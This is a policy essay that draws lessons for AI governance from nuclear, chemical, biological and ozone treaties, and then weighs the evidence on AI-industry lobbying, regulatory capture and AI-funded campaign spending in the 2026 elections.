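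CSIS lists 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

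Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse this result. But one such difference, a government's secret wish for a bomb, could be large, and no data set records it. The number of programmes is also small enough that reclassifying a few of them can change the findings. The study is good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but weaker evidence that it cut the risk to a sixth. It also shows that one shouldn't apply Hoffman's average to every security treaty, because some treaties can work even when the average effect is close to zero.

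### The Baruch Plan and the inspectors who came later

The NPT let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, but the first American proposal would not have. In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the State Department asked a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that inspections would not be enough. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery and carry out all dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. States could run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposedly useless for weapons, though no such fuel is technically possible.

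*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this proposal became the Baruch Plan. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry, added a threat of "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the great powers' veto over atomic matters. He made these changes partly because he did not want to be a mere messenger for other people's work.

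The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its research. The plan, he argued, asked it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to proceed. The Soviet counterproposal was just as lopsided in the other direction. It called for destroying all atomic weapons within three months and left each state to punish its own violators. In the final vote, in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

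Each side thought it had more to lose from control than from a race. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet armies in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for many years, although two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Stalin, meanwhile, saw admitting foreign inspectors as a danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more than Moscow could tolerate. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

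The order of the steps still matters. Both 1946 proposals would have left one of the two main parties worse off from an early stage, and a minimum participation clause could not have fixed that.

Nuclear inspections gained their present powers over 40 years, through the kind of layering that Thelen and Streeck describe. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and in 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and check that nobody diverted material to weapons. Its inspectors at first covered individual facilities. The NPT extended their work to all declared nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted an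 additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and it can only report violations to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts how this worked with Iran. An opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The agency then found Iran in violation, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying, but verification could not hold either Iran or the United States to the agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions,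 and Iran gradually stopped complying.

Verification between the two largest nuclear powers has weakened over time. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could station inspectors permanently at certain of each other's missile plants to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. NTI's *Three Strikes* reports that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference in May 2026 without agreement, for the third time in a row.

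### Biological weapons without inspectors, chemical weapons with them

Biological and chemical weapons can be compared more closely, because many of the same states negotiated a treaty on each. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the following year President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that a ban would discourage poorer states from acquiring biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

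The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention had no means of detecting any of this.

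Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but in 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected the draft. It said inspections would put companies' proprietary information at risk and would not catch determined cheats. The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed routine visits to its plants, so this time the incumbents resisting control included firms that had nothing to do with weapons.

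In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose tasks include compliance and verification. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and its August 2026 session ended with only a short procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The next session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The convention opened for signature more than half a century ago, but it still has no inspectors, and its permanent staff numbers about four.

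The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has its own inspectors, employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under observation. The convention sorts other chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and inspectors visit civilian plants that handle significant amounts. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state may protect trade secrets, for instance by covering equipment or limiting which samples inspectors take, but it must offer another way to settle the suspicion.

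Chemical companies helped work out these rules. Their representatives met governments in Canberra in 1989 and supported the treaty, and several countries held trial inspections at working plants before agreeing on the final text. In the United States, the trade association that ran Responsible Care lobbied the Senate to ratify. It wanted to separate its members from chemical warfare in the public mind and to protect their exports. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American companies stood to lose sales if the Senate refused.

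Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. This is probably the best result in the history of disarmament, but it is incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. Wasil and colleagues report that the other members suspended some of its rights, but Russia vetoed sanctions in the Security Council. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested one of the short-notice inspections it allows, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return.

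Inspections explain only part of the difference between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, though Wasil and colleagues come close to crediting them with all of it when they call verification essential. The weapons themselves also differ. A chemical arsenal consists of thousands of tonnes of material in bunkers, while a biological one can be grown from a vial in a tank that was making vaccine a week earlier, so inspectors would have found less even if the biological convention had allowed them in. Congress had also ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, long before the chemical treaty.

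Hoffman's review found no benefit from oversight bodies in general. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because oversight varies widely. In a human rights treaty, it usually means a committee that reads governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from inspectors watching an incinerator burn nerve agent.

### Genetic engineering since Asilomar

Biologists faced a dual-use problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a modified bacterium might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

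Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match precautions to risk. Harmless experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while more dangerous ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Each institution had to set up a committee to review its own experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. The NIH enforced this penalty in 1981, when it withdrew funding from Martin Cline, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval. Officials loosened the rules from 1978 onwards as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

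Asilomar is often held up as a model for AI. Scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, and they designed rules that officials could relax or tighten. But the scientists who wrote the rules also wanted to do the experiments, and they kept biological weapons off the agenda. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977 and 1978, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The guidelines were voluntary for private companies. The absence of disasters is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the early experiments turned out to pose little risk even without them.

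Deliberate misuse became a prominent concern much later. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which suggested that it might also spread between people. In response, the US government required extra review of work on 15 dangerous agents in 2012, paused funding for some experiments in 2014, and set up a review process for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. That process examined only a handful of projects. A 2024 policy was to combine and broaden the two reviews from May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

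The policies relied mainly on control of federal money. That works reasonably well for universities, which need grants, but it would have little effect on an AI developer that raises its money from investors and customers.

Companies that make DNA to order are more promising targets for controls, because a person who wants to build a virus may have to buy its genes. A group of the largest suppliers agreed in 2009 to screen customers and compare their orders with the sequences of known pathogens. Screening costs money, which puts companies that do it at a disadvantage against those that don't. In 2024 the White House tried to remove this disadvantage by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The same order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise that rule, and they missed this deadline too. At the end of 2025, no federal law required DNA suppliers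 to screen their orders.

In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested how well voluntary screening worked. With the FBI's approval, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The team worked with the software's makers on a patch, and the patched programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Such tests are cheap, repeatable and independent of the companies' own claims, which makes them more like Gujarat's surprise rechecks than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention.

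### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs are dual-use only in a loose sense, because the damage to the ozone layer was unintended. The treaty is still relevant because it changed the behaviour of a powerful industry, and because its designers solved several problems that other negotiators had failed to solve.

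Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed the science and opposed controls. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. The following year DuPont began to support international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

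The change was driven partly by the evidence and partly by business interests. American companies feared that Congress would restrict them while leaving their European rivals free, so a treaty covering everyone was better for them. The substitutes were also harder to make and would sell at higher prices, which favoured large companies with good laboratories. Under regulation, DuPont's main rivals, which had been making a cheap commodity, would have to catch up with it.

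The American and Nordic governments pushed for deep cuts, while the European Community, home to other large producers, resisted until late in the negotiations. The agreement of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its design had four notable features:

- It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.
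- Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later of products that contained them.
- Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote, and the decision would bind everyone.
- Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade measures gave countries a growing incentive to join. Countries that stayed out lost access to members' markets. That loss was small while few countries belonged, but it grew with each new member. The participation clause ensured that members already made up a large share of the market when the treaty took effect. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

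Verification under the Montreal Protocol relied on governments' reports of what their factories produced, but measurements of the atmosphere provided an independent check. In 2018 scientists noticed that levels of CFC-11, a banned gas, were falling more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced a large part of the new emissions to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the authorities there cracked down. Scientists could detect these emissions without first finding the factories, but violations of an AI agreement would not all leave a trace that could be measured this way.

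Countries have phased out about 98 per cent of the substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. It is less certain how much of this was due to the treaty. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC use in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required, which suggests that they were doing what they already wanted. For the United States, official estimates implied that cutting CFCs would be worth many times its cost even if no other country followed. The early cuts are therefore a poor test of whether a treaty can overcome a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty probably mattered more later, when it extended the phase-out to countries that would not have paid for it on their own.

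### What made redesign possible

None of the lasting arrangements fully overrode the interests of incumbents. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and their influence over the IAEA, chemical companies kept their secrets and export markets, biologists resumed their experiments, and DuPont gained a more profitable product. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required both of its main parties to give up something vital without a reliable return. Companies supported two of the more successful treaties partly out of self-interest, so industry support does not prove regulatory capture. It is more useful to ask whether the rule they supported reduced the harm.

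The agreements also differed in how easily they could be revised. A two-thirds majority could tighten the Montreal Protocol's existing limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, instead decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. The working group on biological weapons has similar trouble. An AI agreement that needed unanimous consent for every update would soon be out of date.

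| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Stockpiles and listed chemicals | Very little | Factory output, and gas in the air | Advanced chips, but not copies of a model |
| What the parties can use instead | Allies' protection, other arms | Other arms | Other arms | New chemicals from the same companies | No obvious replacement |
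| Who can produce it | A few states | Many states and companies | Many laboratories | A few large companies | A few developers at the frontier, many more soon after |
| Visible shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Gas attacks in the First World War and by Iraq in the 1980s | None of similar fame | The ozone hole | None of similar scale |

Researchers have studied the nuclear precedent most closely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which support an AI counterpart of the IAEA. Many treat chips as AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers Hatz discusses, argues that focusing on chips could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that states have managed with nuclear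 weapons, if they develop the verification methods in advance.

The nuclear analogy weakens once a model exists, because copies of a trained model can spread in a way that plutonium can't. Chips also give off no radiation that a detector could find. If open-weight models keep following within months of the frontier, a treaty that controls only the largest training runs will delay the spread of frontier capabilities, and the parties will have to decide how to use that time. Hatz also cites research on the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which suggests that an agreement is easier to check if inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. The same AI model may be permitted or forbidden depending on who is using it.

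As with CFCs, a few large companies produce the frontier technology and know more about it than any government does. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI developer that gave up the most capable models would be giving up the product itself. The closest equivalent to the CFC phase-out might be a rule on safeguards, which would reward the developers with the best ones, just as the phase-out rewarded companies with good laboratories.

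States also have less reason to stop developing AI than they had to stop building up nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. Hatz reports a related argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on much until each believes that it cannot win a race safely. But some conditions are better than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

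Shocking events are more likely to lead to a treaty when some of the groundwork has already been done. The bombing of Hiroshima made radical proposals respectable but did not produce an agreement. The discovery of the ozone hole helped negotiators reach an agreement on CFCs because they already had a framework convention and companies had some idea of what could replace the chemicals. Iraq's gas attacks came while diplomats were already working on a chemical weapons treaty. An AI disaster could create a similar opening, and governments will have a better chance of using it if somebody has already tested how to count chips, inspect a data centre or confirm what a model can do.

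### Famous cases and ordinary ones

All four histories are famous, which makes it harder to draw general lessons from them. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and then attribute its success to whatever features it happened to have. Including failures such as the Baruch Plan helps only a little, because five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and a handful of cases will fit many different explanations. For example, a writer could credit the success on CFCs mainly to the small number of producers, trade sanctions, cheap substitutes or the ozone hole.

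Hoffman's averages answer part of this objection because the team did not choose treaties for their fame. The results suggest starting from the assumption that a new treaty outside trade and finance will probably have no measurable effect unless something sets it apart. Enforcement might set a treaty apart, and the cases support this. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol or the Chemical Weapons Convention risked losing trade, and trade treaties are the kind that worked most consistently. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate with tariffs, and because tariffs do much less harm than a war, the threat is easier to believe.

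The evidence behind this agreement is less independent than it appears. Barrett recommended trade measures for climate agreements after his chip experiments with Dannenberg, but he had already drawn the idea partly from the Montreal Protocol. The averages are also subject to selection, because they cover only treaties that somebody has studied quantitatively. A treaty that nearly every state has joined leaves few outsiders for comparison, so the most successful agreements can be the hardest to identify with this method. Proposed treaties that never came into force, like the Baruch Plan, don't appear in the data.

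The averages also don't show whether trade penalties would work for AI. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol cared more about continuing to sell refrigerators than about continuing to make CFCs. A state that expects AI to give it a decisive military or economic lead may accept losing a good deal of trade. If it controls the supply of chips or essential minerals, it can also threaten the other states in return.

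## Evidence of industry influence on AI rules

Evidence of lobbying is not enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. Chemical companies helped design the inspections of their own plants, while drug companies helped defeat inspections for biological weapons. Both industries lobbied for their own interests, but only the second result looks like a loss for the public.

### A test for capture

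The economist George Stigler founded the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He treated regulation as something that industries obtain from politicians in return for votes and money. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the 1930s, which protected railways from competition. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get such a rule, while the millions of customers who each lose a little usually won't.

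Nearly every rule benefits some company, so a determined critic can find capture almost anywhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's actions caused the move. Carpenter's earlier work on drug approval shows why the cause matters. A regulator could approve established companies' drugs faster than newcomers' because it favours those companies or because it trusts the companies it knows best.

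Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, in which the industry has weakened a rule that still does some good. Repeal may be the right answer to strong capture, but repealing a weakly captured rule would leave the public worse off.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, is a good case for the test. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against it. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to changes that cut the maximum first fine to $1 million, dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The changes moved policy in the direction the industry had pushed for. But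 Hochul also wanted the two states' rules to match, and consistent rules could reasonably justify a smaller fine. Weak capture is plausible but unproven, and strong capture is implausible because the law still gives developers duties they would not otherwise have.

### What policy insiders have seen

Most influence happens in private, so *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who had watched it. The interviewees, mostly in the United States, were congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. When they were interviewed in early 2024, none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

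| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Supplying the computing power that universities lack |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers in industry as the only people who understand AI |
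| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |

Companies can set the agenda without deceiving anyone. Some interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, were becoming the starting point for legislation. A legislator who starts with a company's policy is likely to ask how to improve it and may never consider a very different rule. One interviewee added that companies like to argue over technical details because they have the best data and can usually win.

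Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply. People who prioritize innovation can disagree with people who prioritize safety about whether the same rule serves the public or the industry.

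The table shows how many people mentioned each channel, which does not measure how powerful the channel is. Its numbers also reflect early 2024, when donations seemed minor.

Official records show how much companies spend on lobbying, but little about what they gain from it. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of people lobbying Washington on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Meta reported to Congress about $14 million of lobbying in the first half of 2025, on AI and many other subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a little over $1 million. These reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but not what it asked for. This is a serious gap because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less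 supportive in private.

### Counting news stories and citations

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 news stories. The stories were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were arguments that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

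These are instances of attempted influence at most, since a company can break a copyright law without trying to change it. The method cannot show whether an attempt worked. During the European negotiations, for example, the French AI company Mistral sought an exemption with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former government minister. The final Act kept duties for general-purpose models but exempted openly released ones from some of them. A story about Mistral's lobbying would count as an instance of capture whether the company got all, some or none of what it wanted. The French government also had its own reasons to help a national champion, so even what Mistral got may not have been due to its lobbying.

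The count also depends on what journalists cover. Private conversations with officials may produce no stories, while a public dispute can produce many, so the count may be most likely to miss successful influence. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may also be right about a particular rule. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The study is still useful as a catalogue of tactics for other researchers to look for.

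The record for American regulations is more systematic. Federal agencies normally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information issued by ten agencies, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

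Companies do not appear to be overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mainly on websites. Companies were also not unusual in citing their own work. About 55 per cent of self-citations came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

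This is good evidence against one simple account of capture, but citations are a poor measure of how much information a company gives an agency. A developer that cites nothing may still tell an agency something nobody else knows by describing its own unpublished tests. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to submissions, where some companies may have put their evidence. Companies that can meet officials in person also have less need to persuade them in writing.

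The study could not measure what the comments achieved, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had more influence than other commenters on the final text. But Alexander Love, who examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups in order to reject their requests, probably because a rule is easier to defend in court if the agency has answered its critics.

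### Rival AI money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending grew much larger than lobbying spending in 2026, and AI companies and their investors funded opposing sides. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The group told reporters that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to Fortune (2026). On the other side, Anthropic has backed Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

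The two sides spent against each other in one race, a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Public First Action and its allies spent $19 million to support Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost on 23 June by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

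Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. On election night, Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, even though the candidate Anthropic's allies backed had lost.

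It is hard to tell from a single election what effect the money had, because several things could have influenced the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him well known. Calvin is not a neutral witness, and $19 million of support for Bores presumably helped him too. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him.

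Even a failed campaign can serve as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores warned during the race that the attacks would deter legislators from regulating AI. There are counterexamples, such as Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill and who won in Utah on the same day that Bores lost. But election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of being the next target, and nobody has counted the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

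The November elections went no better for the industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent a combined $250 million. They won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The candidate the AI groups spent the most on in the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

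The share of a group's chosen candidates who win is weak evidence of its influence, because the group can raise that share by backing politicians who are already safe. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the AI groups' spending in federal election records. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis.

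A donor to a safe candidate may want access more than a change in the election result. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in an experiment, published in 2016, in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described those members as donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes, but it shows that donors can gain access even when their spending does not change who wins.

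The split between AI companies makes capture harder for any one of them, since a legislator who angers one side can expect help from the other. But it does not guarantee rules that serve the public, because both sides might favour a rule that suits large developers, and delay helps those who want fewer rules. Rogelberg notes that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future, while separate state laws favour Anthropic and its allies. The federal challenge to state AI laws therefore matters to both sides.

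### Three objections

Regulators need to learn from the companies they regulate, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. One interviewee described former officials whom a cryptocurrency exchange had sent to a congressional hearing, where they gave legislators useful expertise mixed with points that served their employer. Listeners with no expertise of their own could hardly have told the two apart. The trial inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention are a better model because they let governments check for themselves what chemical companies had told them.

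Another worry is that safety rules will protect large companies from small ones. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench its leading firms, which can influence the drafting and afford to comply. He would rely on general laws about fraud, contracts and harm to others, which courts can apply to new technologies. The European Union's privacy law provides evidence that this kind of entrenchment happens. After it took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and smaller suppliers lost business. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this was capture only if Google had steered the law in that direction.

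Most of the AI industry's money has so far gone to opposing strict rules. Ball notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulations that would keep out competitors. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought compliance costs could hardly matter to a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run. But another suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that rivals have to bear the same costs. That could be one reason Anthropic supports regulation, alongside a sincere belief that it is needed. For frontier models, the danger to competition seems greatest if old thresholds come to cover small companies. General laws avoid that problem, but courts mostly act after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

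Ball objects to a central AI regulator mainly because many groups besides AI companies would want to control it. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies stand to lose if AI can do their work. They could press the regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's advice. Ball thinks such conflicts belong in a legislature, where politicians have to weigh them openly. Officials also have their own interests, including getting larger budgets and avoiding blame.

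This is a strong argument against giving one agency power over every use of AI. It is weaker against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, because a rule on securing a model's parameters offers lawyers little protection from competition. Industry could also influence private regulators. Hadfield and Clark, who propose using them, warn that these regulators might collude with the AI companies that buy their services and help those companies cheat on the government's goals.

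### Do the remedies work?

Disclosure is the most common proposal for curbing industry influence. It lets outsiders trace money, and much of the research on lobbying depends on it. But most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that it was enough, and the 2026 elections support that doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke the disclosure rules. Even if reports were accurate, voters would not learn from them what a company said in a private meeting. Publishing the texts that companies send to officials would help more, because researchers could compare them with the final rule.

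Cooling-off periods, which bar officials from lobbying for a set time after they leave government, address a real problem. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for connections as well as expertise. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later joined private firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show off their skills.

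The bans have had modest success. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman (2014) found that a one-year ban on lobbying by senior congressional staff slowed their move into registered lobbying. It did not stop them from advising lobbyists behind the scenes. A long ban could also discourage the few people with the right AI skills from working for the government. A narrower rule might do less damage. It could, for example, bar an official who has tested a company's models from joining that company for a year or two.

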